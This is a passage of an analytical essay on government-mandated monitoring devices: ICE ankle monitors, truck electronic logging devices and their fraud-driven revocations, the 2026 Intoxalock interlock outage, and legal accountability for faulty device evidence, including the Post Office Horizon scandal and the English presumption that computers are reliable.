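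ICE expanded its use of ankle monitors quickly, more than doubling the number in about a year and a half. Few people outside the agency knew of the order behind the expansion when it was issued, and the plaintiffs describe a rule adopted in secret. Kocher (2026), in *This Is Really an Alternative Form of Detention*, calls the total the highest he has seen in years of studying the data. Section 24220 is also a large change, but it has met years of open resistance and delay. These cases suggest that a change few people know about meets less resistance than a small one.

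A mandate's scope does not inevitably grow. ICE's programme halved after 2022, the truck limiter was dropped, and several data limits are still in force. But a mandate is likely to acquire new uses if it stores identifiable data about people under a rule that officials can change by themselves.

### What separates the mandates that grew

Ankle monitoring has grown the most, and the people who must wear the monitors have the least power to resist. They are defendants, convicted people and immigrants facing deportation, and they can be detained for refusing the device. Even a favourable ruling may not protect them. RFK Human Rights, whose lawyers represent a person known as N.N., says that a judge ordered N.N.'s release on bond with no further conditions. ICE then called N.N. to an appointment and fitted an ankle monitor.

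Truckers can refuse a job, and the owner-operators' association has sued, lobbied and filed comments on their behalf for decades. It could not stop the electronic log mandate, but its first lawsuit led to an explicit ban on harassment, and the speed limiter mandate, which it also opposed, never became law. The immigrants filed their class action a year after the email, when nearly 50,000 people were already wearing the devices.

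Organised groups do not always restrain a mandate, though. Large US carriers came to back electronic logs that would bind their rivals, and established EU hauliers had a similar interest in bringing vans under the tachograph rules. Device suppliers gain from any expansion, whoever has to use the devices. An organised group's effect therefore depends on whether it bears the cost of the next expansion or profits from it.

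The legal form of a limit also matters. Limits in a standing statute or EU regulation have mostly survived, and changing them took a public vote. By the plaintiffs' account, ICE set aside case-by-case assessment with one email. Its duty to publish its figures lapsed when Congress did not renew it. But legislatures have also expanded mandates by statute, as with the lifetime-monitoring laws and the Texas felony, and the EU legislature loosened its own limit on tachograph data.

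There are too few cases to measure how much each factor contributes, and the factors tend to occur together. Truckers had both an effective lobby and a statutory limit on their data, while immigrants had neither. The EU's driver-attention rule is a partial exception, because car buyers have no comparable lobby and its limit on data has still held so far. The Massachusetts ruling is another, since a defendant with little political power won because the statute named a narrow purpose and a court enforced it.

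In the US, the pre-2000 engine exemption is the main evidence that an agency rule can last without a statute behind it. But to change that exemption, FMCSA has to propose the change, take public comments and defend the result in court. If the plaintiffs' account is right, ICE did none of this before it sent the email, and a future administration could reverse the policy just as quickly, then reinstate it.

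## Who certifies the device and what happens when the supplier fails

A law that requires people to use a device has to settle which devices count and what people should do when a device or its supplier stops working. In the United States in 2026, the first question caused trouble for truckers and the second for drivers with interlocks.

*Certification* is a formal statement that a product meets a required standard. Under *self-certification*, the maker issues that statement without an independent test beforehand. Under *independent testing*, an outside body, usually one accredited by the government, examines the device and decides whether it passes. Under *agency approval*, the maker may not sell the device until a public authority approves it. A regime can combine these, as EU vehicle approval does when a national authority relies on a road test by an outside body.

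Manufacturers certify their own devices for the US list of electronic truck logs. The list looks like agency approval because the regulator, FMCSA, publishes it and carriers must choose from it.

### How a truck log gets onto the list and off it

The transport lawyer Brandon Wiseman (2025), in *FMCSA to tighten ELD self-certification process*, describes how registration has worked since 2017, and FMCSA explains in its notices what follows when it withdraws a device. Together they give this sequence:

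1. The maker compares its device with the technical specification in the federal rules.
2. It sends FMCSA a declaration that the device complies, with the required documents.
3. FMCSA adds the device to the public list without testing it.
4. A carrier buys the device and fits it to its trucks.
5. If FMCSA later finds that the device falls short, it revokes the registration. Carriers have up to 60 days to fit another model, and their drivers use paper logs or logging software in the meantime.
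6. After the deadline, inspectors treat a driver who still uses the device as having no log, and order him to stop driving.

A maker that corrects the faults can get its device back on the list, but Gallagher (2025), in *Revoked ELDs up 62% so far in 2025*, reports that this is uncommon.

Self-certification quickly created a large market, as FMCSA wanted at the start. The list had 1,133 devices on 17 October 2025 (Mahoney, 2025, *FMCSA removes five ELDs, warns fleets to switch by Dec. 16*). But some devices failed to record changes of duty status, some broke down while sending logs to inspectors, and others allowed edits that the rules forbid. These faults came to light only after carriers had bought the devices and started using them, as Wiseman points out, so the carriers in effect did the testing.

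### Why a carrier may prefer a weak device

Buyers usually help keep a product reliable, because they stop paying for one that doesn't work. But an ELD's records can be used against the carrier that pays for it, so a carrier that wants extra driving hours gains from a device that undercounts them.

A truck averaging 55 mph covers 605 miles in the 11 hours a driver may legally drive. If the driver stays at the wheel for 15 hours and someone erases the excess hours from the log, the truck covers 825 miles. The carrier gets 36 per cent more work from the truck that day and can charge less per mile. FreightCaviar, an industry newsletter, reports that carriers with genuine logs struggle to match the rates of those that falsify them. A provider can therefore win customers by making its device easy to cheat, and a regime that accepts the provider's word does little to stop it.

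The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious US accidents, found such a carrier after a truck hit a bus in 2022 (Lockridge, 2025, *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System*). The truck's log showed two drivers taking turns, but investigators found no evidence that the second one existed. The driver told them that his employer, Triton Logistics, had instructed him to stop when he ran out of hours, phone the company's hours-of-service department, and wait while its staff logged him out and logged in a new name so that he could keep driving. FMCSA's review after the crash found other instances.

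Triton's own staff created the false accounts. In other cases the device's provider falsified the records. Overdrive's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* reports that drivers at Extra Mile International, a 200-truck fleet, swore in court declarations that the fleet's log came with an on-demand editing service that routinely gave them extra hours.

Inspectors have trouble detecting tampering at the roadside. Jeremy Disbrow of the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), an association of the officials who inspect trucks, said that "tampered ELDs usually look perfect". He added that some providers also alter the shipping papers to match the false log. A forged electronic record is more useful to the forger than a forged paper logbook, because inspectors know that the driver wrote the logbook but tend to trust a record made by a machine.

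### The November 2026 removals

FMCSA removed 133 devices from the list on 12 November 2026, the most it had ever removed at once. The agency revoked 121 of them, and providers withdrew the other 12 voluntarily (Lockridge, *133 ELDs Revoked as ATA Pushes Certification Reform*, 2026). The list had about 1,050 devices in September, so FMCSA removed roughly one in eight. In all of 2025 it had revoked 38, over 80 per cent more than in 2024 (FreightWaves, *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors*, 2026).

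The agency described three kinds of fraud. Some providers allegedly ran a support line that carriers could call to erase driving time and insert rest periods while the truck was on the road. Others uploaded false logs during roadside inspections while the officer waited for the real ones. Others produced logs that showed trucks travelling at up to 130 mph.

The logs show impossible speeds because forgers shorten the driving time and leave the miles alone. The miles are hard to hide, since they also appear on the odometer and in the delivery papers. If a forger makes a 12-hour trip at 55 mph look like one at 130 mph, the log shows just over five hours at the wheel, and the driver appears to have almost six legal driving hours left that day. Claiming 65 mph would attract far less attention, so the logs with absurd speeds probably came from the careless providers.

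*Cracking down on fraud* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) shows FMCSA's administrator, Derek Barrs, in the passenger seat of a parked truck as a driver demonstrates how a provider can reset his log. The American Trucking Associations (ATA), which represents large carriers, and the owner-operators' association both supported FMCSA's removal of electronic logging devices, according to *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals* (Guthrie, 2026). The owner-operators' association had fought the mandate in court, but its members who obey the limits on hours lose business to those who pay for falsified logs.

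Revoking devices also costs honest carriers money. FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) explains that a fleet that had chosen a revoked device in good faith, from the government's own list, had until mid-January 2027 to replace it. After that, its drivers risked being ordered to stop. FleetOwner's *FMCSA reinstates Forza ELD after temporary removal from approved device list* (2026) reports that one of the devices, Forza ELD, was back on the list on 18 November, six days after its removal. Either its provider had a small fault to fix or the agency had acted too hastily. A fleet that replaced its Forza units in the first week spent the money unnecessarily and would have lost little by waiting. More than 100 of the other devices stayed off the list.

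### Vetting since December 2025

The removals came almost a year after FMCSA changed how it handles applications. *Securing Our Roads* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026) reports that fraudulent devices were being used to break the hours limits and presents the new vetting as the department's answer. FMCSA staff now verify the applicant's contact details, read the technical documents and look at images of the device. They also compare the application with devices that are already listed, revoked or still under review. Then they approve it, ask for more information, send it for further review or deny it.

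Comparing the addresses and owners of providers should catch a revoked provider that applies again as a new company. Zach Meiborg, who runs a trucking company and campaigns against log fraud, says that providers whose devices FMCSA revokes copy their code and open a new company the following week. In May 2026 the agency revoked two devices, Dragon ELD and Action ELD, that shared an address and ownership with Phoenix ELD, the product that court documents linked to the editing scheme at Extra Mile.

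Removing a device from the list is less effective against a provider that can return with a new name, a new address and the same software. In *White-labeled and vulnerable*, Joe Ohr, chief operating officer of the National Motor Freight Traffic Association, a trade body that researches truck security, writes that about three-quarters of the registered devices appear to share hardware and software with others on the list. These are *white-label* products, which one company makes and many others sell under their own names. The association estimates that about 720 of the 1,050 registered devices may have the same underlying weakness. Even if all 133 devices removed in November were among those 720, almost 590 would remain, and a carrier could replace a removed device with another that works the same way.

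Ohr wants FMCSA to revoke whole families of devices when it finds a weakness or a deliberate means of cheating. That goes too far as a general rule. Relabeling another firm's product is ordinary business, and an honest provider may use the same hardware as a dishonest one that edits logs on its own servers. Revoking the largest family could remove two-thirds of the list and send the customers back to paper. His other proposal, that every applicant list its software components, would be much less disruptive and would let the agency see which products are the same.

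The new vetting also still relies on suppliers to declare their own devices compliant. FMCSA does not test devices in a laboratory or on the road, and Wiseman calls its role "procedural rather than technical". A well-written application for a device with a hidden editing function could still pass.

### The truckers' plan for independent certification

Since 2021, Canada has required an independent body accredited by Transport Canada to inspect a device's hardware, test its software and check how well it resists tampering before the maker can sell it. Transport Topics' *ATA, CVSA Call for Third-Party ELD Certification* reports that the large carriers and the inspectors have jointly asked for something similar in the US.

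The ATA set out its plan on 16 November 2026, four days after the removals. *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge, 2026) reports six recommendations, and the association thinks FMCSA could carry out three of them fairly quickly without new regulations. The main recommendation is independent certification. *ATA proposes six steps after FMCSA revokes authorization for 133 ELDs* (AiSeek, 2026), an automated digest of trade-press reports, gives more detail. FMCSA would pay for a system to accredit outside certifiers but keep control of technical matters and enforcement. Software would scan logs for signs of forgery, such as file numbers out of sequence or distances no truck could cover, and a person would review whatever it flagged. Providers would have to prove they have a presence in the United States, so that the agency and the police could reach them.

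The scanning might prevent more fraud than the testing. A laboratory examines the device that the maker submits, but the November frauds happened later, on the provider's servers and telephone lines. A dishonest provider could submit a clean version and add the editing function in an update. FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* (2026) reports that the plan includes continuing reviews after a device has passed, which partly meets this objection. Those reviews would have to cover the provider's systems and staff, which is closer to auditing a company than to testing a product.

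Triton's staff used ordinary accounts for invented drivers, a method that would have worked even on a device that passed every test. To counter this, the safety board recommended an *audit log* that records who logged in, who changed the list of drivers, and when. An investigator could then see that a carrier's office had created a second driver just as the first ran out of hours.

Independent testing also costs money. Wiseman, who favours closer oversight, accepts that it limits the range of devices and can raise their price. He expects the tighter vetting to make little difference to fleets that already use well-known brands, and the same is probably true of testing. Small carriers that buy the cheapest device would pay most of the extra cost. Their compliance also changed most under the mandate, so a working device matters most for them. Wiseman argues for the Canadian system because it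 checks devices thoroughly, but evidence that Canadian drivers falsify fewer logs would make a stronger case.

The ATA cites an analysis from a forthcoming report by the inspectors' alliance, the CVSA, in which fleets with ELD tampering violations had a 56 per cent higher rate of reportable crashes than the comparison group. This correlation could arise even if tampering caused no crashes. A firm that falsifies logs may also neglect its brakes and hire inexperienced drivers. Fleets that crash get more scrutiny, so officials are more likely to discover their tampering, as they did at Triton. And if the alliance counted crashes per truck instead of per mile, the extra driving alone would raise the rate. In the example above, a truck that covers 36 per cent more miles would have 36 per cent more crashes with no change in the danger of each mile.

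One error would instead make the gap look smaller than it is, because tampering is hard to detect and the comparison group must therefore include some fleets that cheat. Some of the 56 per cent quite likely reflects tired drivers, but the figure cannot show how much, and it is not an estimate of what independent certification would prevent.

### The Intoxalock outage

Certification concerns whether a device works as the law intends when the customer buys it, but many devices also depend on their supplier every month. Intoxalock, an Iowa company, supplies ignition interlocks to about 150,000 drivers in 46 states, according to Security Boulevard's *Intoxalock Vehicle Breathalyzers Downed by Cyberattack, Leave Drivers Stranded*. On 14 March 2026 the company suffered a cyberattack and paused some systems as a precaution.

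The breath testers went on working, but the service centres could no longer calibrate them. An interlock that misses its calibration date stops the car from starting, even if the driver is sober. CT Mirror, a Connecticut news site, reported that the company began offering customers a ten-day extension on 18 March and restored calibration and installation on 22 March. Drivers whose cars had already locked might still need someone to take the car to a service centre. One business in Massachusetts had cars standing idle for days, and a repair shop in Maine had a full car park for at least a week.

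The company offered roadside assistance and promised to repay towing and other direct costs, but not the price of the calibration. It said it had received no ransom demand and that no customer data had leaked. It gave few details of the attack, so it is unclear whether the attackers stopped the calibrations or the company stopped them as a precaution.

Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026) put the number of people unable to drive in the "thousands". The outage locked out only drivers whose calibration fell due, so not all 150,000 users were affected. The best direct evidence is the company's estimate for Connecticut, where it believed that 7 to 10 per cent of its about 6,000 customers, or 420 to 600 people, had needed a calibration since the attack. If the same share applied to all 150,000 users, the national figure would be 10,500 to 15,000.

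Calibration schedules allow a rough check on this. Drivers usually need a calibration every 30 to 60 days, and four days passed before the company offered extensions. If appointments fall evenly through the year, between 7 and 13 per cent of users, or 10,000 to 20,000 people, would come due in four days. About one user in ten is a reasonable estimate. It could be too low for Connecticut, where some drivers must calibrate every 25 to 30 days. For the country as a whole it could be too high, since the disruption seemed to be concentrated in the eastern half and drivers who had gone to a service centre early would have avoided it.

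For a sober driver, the effect was the same as a false alarm. But faulty sensors block individual drivers at different times, whereas the attack blocked thousands in the same week and filled the service centres that were supposed to help them.

### Failing open and failing locked

A device *fails open*, as truck logs do, if the person can continue the activity unmonitored or with a weaker substitute when the device or its supplier stops working. It *fails locked* if the activity has to stop until someone restores the device, as happens with interlocks, at least once the calibration date has passed.

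Three years before the Intoxalock attack, on 6 September 2023, ransomware hit Orbcomm, which supplies logs to dozens of trucking companies (The Record, 2023). *ELD Company Orbcomm Hit With Ransomware Attack* (Transport Topics, 2023) reports that one customer lost the logs and satellite positions of its entire fleet, and that Orbcomm aimed to restore service by 28 September. That outage was expected to last almost three times as long as Intoxalock's. Drivers kept working because FMCSA let them use paper logs.

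| What fails | What the driver may do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| One truck's log malfunctions | Drive, with paper logs | Eight days to repair or replace it |
| FMCSA revokes the device | Drive, with paper logs or logging software | Up to 60 days |
| Attack on Orbcomm, 2023 | Drive, with paper logs | Under a federal extension while service was down |
| Attack on Intoxalock, 2026 | Nothing, once calibration was overdue; ten more days for those who got an extension | Eight days until service returned |

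The Trucker gives the eight-day rule for malfunctions, of which FMCSA reminded carriers after a Microsoft outage disrupted some logs.

The case for failing open is that the person who relies on the device did not cause the fault and usually cannot fix it. Stopping her punishes the wrong person, and in trucking it would also stop the freight. Drivers can also go back to paper logs, which they used for about 80 years. Paper is worse evidence, but using it for a few days loses little because most drivers would have kept within the limits anyway.

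Failing open invites abuse when the person being monitored can cause the failure. If a broken log excused a driver from keeping one, logs would break often, which is a good reason for the eight-day limit when a device breaks. Dills, in *Can truckers get more time to replace an FMCSA-revoked ELD?*, compares that limit with the 60 days a driver gets after a device is revoked. The second period is more than seven times as long and harder to defend. Carriers that chose a device because it erased their hours get two months of paper logs, the easiest kind to falsify, while FMCSA encourages inspectors not to cite them for using the revoked device. The agency needs the long period for fleets that bought the device innocently, and it has no quick way to tell the two groups apart.

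The case for failing locked is strongest where skipping service would let someone escape monitoring. An offender who could drive with an overdue interlock would have no reason to visit the service centre, where the technician looks for tampering and downloads the log. Without recalibration, the sensor's readings would also gradually become less reliable. And people under these orders have already driven drunk, so leaving them unmonitored is riskier than letting a trucker use a paper log.

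None of that applies to a supplier's outage, which the offender cannot cause. A car on an extension still won't start without a clean breath, so ten extra days add little risk. The company's remedy was therefore sensible, but it came four days late. A state could write it into its rules in advance, automatically postponing every calibration date when a supplier cannot provide the service. The state would need to check that the outage was real, because a supplier could otherwise invoke the rule when its centres were merely understaffed.

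Suppliers could also let service centres calibrate devices offline and send the records later, which would have kept their customers driving in March. Calibration does not obviously require a connection to head office. But records that reach the company days later are easier to falsify, and truck-log providers have already shown that some people in the supply chain will do that for a fee.

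## Who answers when the device is wrong

Intoxalock promised to repay its customers' towing costs after the outage, but money is only part of what a person needs when a mandated device fails her. *Accountability* here means four separate things:

- *Explanation*: someone has to find out what went wrong and tell the person affected.
- *Correction*: someone has the power to cancel the alert or lift the penalty before it does more harm.
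- *Appeal*: the person can take her case to somebody who did not make the original decision.
- *Payment*: someone other than the victim bears the loss.

A system can remedy a device's error without explaining it or holding anyone responsible. A judge can free a man without anyone finding out why his monitor failed, and a supplier can refund a fee while denying any fault.

### From a lost signal to a cell

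In February 2017 officials in Wisconsin fitted Cody McCormick with a satellite ankle monitor. State law requires him to wear it for life because of a sexual offence in Minnesota, which had not required one. He lived at his grandmother's house in the countryside, where phone reception was poor, and the monitor lost contact with the state's monitoring centre. Police found him exactly where he was supposed to be, but he still spent about three days in jail and lost his job at his family's restaurant. The Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism's *State GPS Monitoring Has Huge Problems*, published in 2018, tells his story from interviews and official records. Several people could have stopped the alert on its way to the jail:

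| Stage | What happens | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Device | The monitor loses its signal or power, or registers a broken strap | The wearer, by moving or recharging; the supplier, by replacing a bad unit |
| Monitoring centre | Staff review the alert, call the wearer and may issue a warrant | Staff, by comparing the alert with the device's repair history |
| Arrest | Local police look for the wearer | The police or sheriff, by declining to jail him |
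| Jail | The Department of Corrections investigates | The department, by releasing him |
| Hearing | The department has to justify a longer penalty | A hearing officer or judge |

Staff at the centre are best placed to stop a false alert, because they can do so before anyone loses a day's work. In May 2017 the centre issued 52 arrest warrants. According to department records, 13 were for people whose equipment was having technical trouble around the same time. The department therefore already had information that would have justified a second look, though the overlap does not prove that a fault caused each warrant.

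Whether someone is jailed on a warrant caused by a device error can depend on the county. Brian Schmidt, the sheriff of Price County, refused to jail a man because the warrant seemed to result from a malfunction. McCormick's case was similar, but nobody refused to jail him.

Once a wearer is in jail, the department may hold him for up to three working days while it investigates, or longer with an extension. Someone arrested on a Thursday evening could stay there until Tuesday. Aaron Hicks spent three days in jail over a tampering alert before the department found no evidence of tampering.

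A hearing usually comes too late to help someone detained for a short time. In *Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972), the US Supreme Court required states to give people on parole a prompt preliminary hearing and then a fuller one, where they can see the evidence and normally question witnesses. This protects them from returning to prison for years because of a false alert. But a man released after three days may never reach a hearing, in which case no independent person decides whether the alert was false.

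The department's spokesman, Tristan Cook, said, "There is no such thing as a 'false alert.'" He explained that if the centre cannot resolve an alert, it has the wearer arrested to protect the public and comply with a law that requires continuous tracking. A lost signal is indeed a gap in tracking, and staff cannot always tell from a distance whether a fault or an escape caused it. Officials elsewhere have missed real escapes, with fatal results. But if no alert can be false, the department never has an error to explain or pay for. Jailing McCormick also gave the department no new information, since the police had already found him at home.

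Cecelia Klingele, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues that the department should investigate without jailing people unless they pose an immediate risk. That would require officials to know who is dangerous. According to Weisburd's (2023) report on the Wisconsin programme, the state had assessed none of the 514 people on lifetime monitoring for their risk of reoffending.

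Wisconsin Watch's *GPS problems and solutions* (2013) reported that thirteen people blamed false alerts from their GPS monitors for sending them to jail. Wisconsin Watch described one of them, James Morgan, standing in his bedroom with a photographer while his monitor repeatedly signalled that he was out of range. Lawmakers asked for a study of the technology's reliability, but it never took place. By 2018 the number of people monitored had roughly doubled, and officials could not produce any evaluation of the system. However, wearers said malfunctions had become less frequent, and a defence lawyer in Madison said better technology had largely solved the problem for her clients.

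### Paying for the monitor

The way agencies write their rules can also make a wearer responsible for the supplier's faults. For *Electronic Prisons*, Weisburd and ten law students examined 247 policies, contracts and other records from 101 agencies, as summarised in George Washington University's *New Study Casts Doubt on Electronic Ankle Monitors as Alternative to Incarceration* (2021). They found rules so vague that officials could interpret them differently. A wearer could return to jail for failing to charge the device or not charging it long enough.

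Requiring wearers to keep a monitor charged is reasonable only if the battery works. In Wisconsin, 93 of the 135 repair requests that staff filed in May 2017 concerned charging or batteries. One wearer, Steven Nichols, said his fully charged monitor was beeping by the end of a 50-minute drive, although the maker, BI, advertised up to 80 hours of battery life. George Drake, a consultant on corrections technology, said the department waited for batteries to die when it could have replaced them at about 300 days. Under a strict charging rule, a wearer could go to jail because the department chose to wait.

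Most of the jurisdictions in the study also charged wearers for the device. Fees, court costs and the necessary phone and internet service came to between $2,800 and $5,000 a year. The ACLU's *Three People Share How Ankle Monitoring Devices Fail, Harm, and Stigmatize* quotes one wearer whose mother paid $105 a week, or $5,460 a year, for the monitor alone. Its lights once flashed for two or three hours, and the wearer could not reach anybody to ask why.

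When an agency passes the cost of monitoring on to wearers, it has less reason to drop a poor supplier, and the wearers, who do have a reason, cannot choose another. The usual argument for fees is that someone has to pay for monitoring, on which Wisconsin spent about $9.7 million a year for 1,258 people, or roughly $7,700 each. Refunding the fee after a false arrest would do little. At $105 a week, the refund for three days would be $45, which does not compensate for a lost job.

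### An interlock, a truck log and a car that brakes

Suppose a driver rinses with mouthwash that contains alcohol and blows into her interlock a minute later. The device measures alcohol in her mouth that never reached her blood, so the car won't start and the log records a failure. This residue usually fades within about 15 minutes, so she can wait and blow again. Under Washington state's rules, a reading of 0.04 or more is not a violation if a second test within ten minutes is lower and the camera shows that the same person gave both samples.

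That is a good safeguard because the device itself produces the evidence that clears her. But the ten-minute limit is shorter than the time the residue can take to fade. If she waits 15 minutes to be safe, her car will start, but the violation will stay on her record. That violation could extend her time on the interlock unless she persuades the licensing agency to disregard it.

A truck driver has less control, because the carrier buys the device and he cannot replace it. FleetOwner's *FMCSA revokes nine ELDs; carriers have 60 days to replace noncompliant devices* (2026) reports that from 14 April inspectors would order drivers still using the revoked devices off the road. The regulator's notice names each device and the standard it failed, so the reason is clear enough. Inspectors normally keep a driver without a valid log off the road for ten hours. A driver who earns 60 cents a mile and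 misses a full 11-hour day at 55 mph loses $363. He can ask the regulator to review the inspection record, but it would do so only after the stop and would find that the inspector was right.

In the crash on the A40 in France, where a Peugeot braked with nothing in front of it, the people on the road had the least access to an explanation. The driver could describe what happened, but the carmaker controls the software. Drivers of newer cars may not have much better access, because EU rules reserve the new crash recorders' data for authorities researching accidents. Insurers usually hold the driver behind responsible for a rear-end collision, so he or his insurer pays unless somebody proves that the car in front was defective.

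| | Ankle monitor loses signal | Interlock detects mouthwash | Regulator revokes truck log | Car brakes without cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can explain | Monitoring agency and supplier | Service company | Regulator | Carmaker |
| Who can correct | Monitoring centre | Driver, with a second test | Carrier, by replacing it | Garage or carmaker |
| Where to appeal | Hearing officer or court | Licensing agency or court | Regulator, after the stop | Court |
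| Who bears the loss first | Wearer: liberty, wages | Driver: time, perhaps a longer order | Driver: pay; carrier: new device, late load | People in both cars, and their insurers |

### Suing the supplier

Lawsuits over the March 2026 interlock outage may test how much of such a loss a supplier must repay. *Litigation grows against Iowa maker of ignition locks* (Kauffman, 2026) reports that five customers sued Intoxalock's parent company in federal court in Iowa, and a sixth filed a similar claim in July. They accuse it of negligence, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, saying that it neglected basic security such as encryption and software updates. They want to represent everyone affected, a group their lawyers put in the "tens of thousands".

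The lead plaintiff, Derrick Curry of Illinois, says his car shut off while he was driving down a city street. He paid more than $700 for a tow, missed work the next day and lost his job the day after. He then paid another $300 to tow the car to the shop that would remove the device. Interlocks are not supposed to stop a moving car, so his lawyers will have to show how this happened. The company's offer to reimburse towing would cover about $1,000 of his losses, but not the lost job.

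Curry and the others also allege that the attackers stole customer data. The company said in March that no customer data had leaked, but in July it told the court it was still working out which data and how many customers the attack had affected. It said it was open to discussing a settlement once it knew. On 30 July the judge paused the five original cases until 1 February 2027, more than ten months after the attack, so there is no ruling yet on the company's liability.

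The contract claim may be the strongest, because US courts often refuse damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial, as with lost wages and towing bills. Ankle-monitor wearers are in an even weaker position because the agency usually chooses the supplier and negotiates the contract. Massachusetts replaced all 3,000 of its monitors in 2016 after finding that they had poor phone coverage, but this did not compensate wearers who had already been jailed because of the fault.

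In the EU, a carmaker is liable for injury or damage from a defective product even if it was not careless, but under the 1985 rules the injured person has to prove the defect. A new directive, passed in 2024, eases this burden for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly covers software. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The new rules do not apply to older cars, such as a 2020 Peugeot, and they do not cover damage to the defective car itself.

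### The presumption that the computer worked

When a prosecutor produces a computer record, English criminal courts presume that the computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this as a common-law presumption, meaning that judges developed it. Green's *Computer says guilty* (2023) explains that lawyers first applied it to mechanical instruments.

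A defendant can rebut the presumption. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* says that in principle she needs only a little evidence of a fault. The prosecutor must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the record is reliable. But the evidence of a fault is often in error logs, repair records or code that only the operator or supplier has. She needs this evidence to raise a doubt, but a court may not order anyone to hand it over until she has raised one.

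Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had misused the computer, that it had been working properly, and that any faults had not affected the result (Parallel Parliament's House of Lords transcript, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law.

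The clearest failure under the presumption is the Post Office scandal. Horizon was accounting software that Fujitsu built for British post office branches, not a monitoring device. From 1999 the Post Office prosecuted the subpostmasters who ran the branches when Horizon showed money missing from their accounts. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions. In December 2019 a High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found that software errors could have caused such shortfalls. The claimants in that case had to fight for access to Fujitsu's log of known errors.

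Sources disagree about how far the presumption was to blame for the Post Office convictions. Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* says the Post Office relied on it in the prosecutions. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a post on the journalist's blog Post Office Scandal, says its author knows of no subpostmaster's trial in which anyone quoted the presumption. DIGIT reports that the government attributes the convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and believes no change to the presumption can stop a party from misleading a court.

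The government has a point, but a rule requiring proof would still help. If prosecutors had been required to show that Horizon worked, they would have needed a named person to say so, and that person could have been questioned or charged with lying. Under a presumption, no one has to say anything. Restoring section 69 would not be enough, though. According to Parallel Parliament's transcript, Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the Lords about a Northumberland postmistress whose conviction had just been overturned. He said the Post Office had prosecuted her in 1998, when section 69 was still in force.

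The aftermath shows how hard it is to get the four kinds of accountability once a court has accepted a wrong record. Parliament quashed most of the convictions by statute in 2024 because separate appeals would have taken too long. The state is paying compensation, but *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes the process as slow and adversarial. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti was still asking a minister what Fujitsu had done to repay taxpayers and victims.

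Regulators may not be able to get an explanation even from the lawyers involved. *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* (Rose, 2026) reports that the body that disciplines barristers cannot compel anyone to produce evidence. The solicitors' regulator can, but in September 2026 the High Court ruled in another case that this power does not cover legally privileged material, such as a firm's confidential advice to a client. The regulator has permission to seek an appeal directly to the Supreme Court.

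### Should a reading count as proof?

Ministers have defended the presumption mainly as a way to avoid delays. Viscount Camrose told the Lords in 2024 that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so a new burden of proof could hold up prosecutors. The Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports the same concern from the Ministry of Justice about having to prove that every device worked. Another reason to rely on readings is that an interlock applies the same limit to everyone who blows into it, whereas a police officer judging whether someone seems drunk may treat people differently.

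These are good reasons to let a reading start an investigation, but weaker reasons to let it decide a disputed case. The burden would be small if the authority had to prove the reading only when someone contested it or faced jail. In Wisconsin, more than 260,000 alerts in May 2017 led to 52 warrants, so checking the device's history before each arrest would have meant fewer than two checks a day. In the debate published on Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot summarised a letter from the minister, Baroness Levitt, about other countries' rules. He said France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and India has a strict process for authenticating records. He pointed out that their courts had not ground to a halt.

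A second objection is that defendants would demand a supplier's code in every case to cause delay. US courts have dealt with this in drunk-driving cases that rely on police breath testers, which are similar to interlocks. In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's highest court considered outside experts' reviews of one tester's code. It accepted the machine as generally reliable but ordered changes, including a fix for an error that could affect the result when a driver gave a third breath sample. The code review thus confirmed most readings and found a fault that drivers could not have discovered themselves.

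In *State v. Underdahl* (2009), Minnesota's highest court required defendants who wanted a breath tester's source code to show that it was relevant. The court granted one defendant's request because he submitted expert evidence of how errors in the code could matter, and refused the other defendant's because he submitted nothing to show relevance. This requirement keeps out speculative requests, but a defendant who cannot afford an expert may never obtain the code.

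Logs are usually easier to disclose than code, and for ankle monitors they are more useful. McCormick needed the centre's record of lost connections, not BI's software, to show that his grandmother's house had poor reception. That record covered every wearer and included 56,853 lost connections across 895 people in one month. A rule that gave each accused wearer her own device's connection, battery and repair history would protect most of those falsely accused without exposing any trade secrets.

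Probable Futures, a research project on AI in policing, proposed to the ministry that prosecutors should have to show that a device is reliable, with three levels of scrutiny, one of them for regulated devices that follow fixed rules. This answers much of the objection about delay, because a court would not have to examine a well-tested breath tester as closely as software that estimates probabilities. The weakness is that a regulated device may still be unreliable. The self-certified truck logs were on a government list too, and 133 of them came off it in a single day.

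### Reform in England and Wales

The ministry asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025 and had announced no replacement when the Lords took up the subject a year later. Baroness Chakrabarti first proposed restoring section 69. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from the legal charity JUSTICE, supported the proposal. She then offered a more flexible version that would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

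Chakrabarti withdrew that proposal on 10 March 2026. Lord Arbuthnot had left a meeting with the minister believing that she would deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure, and Chakrabarti trusted her to do so. Baroness Kidron asked how a person could contest a glitch without proper access to the system that produced it, according to the debate on Parallel Parliament. The act became law on 8 May without Chakrabarti's clause, according to UK Parliament.

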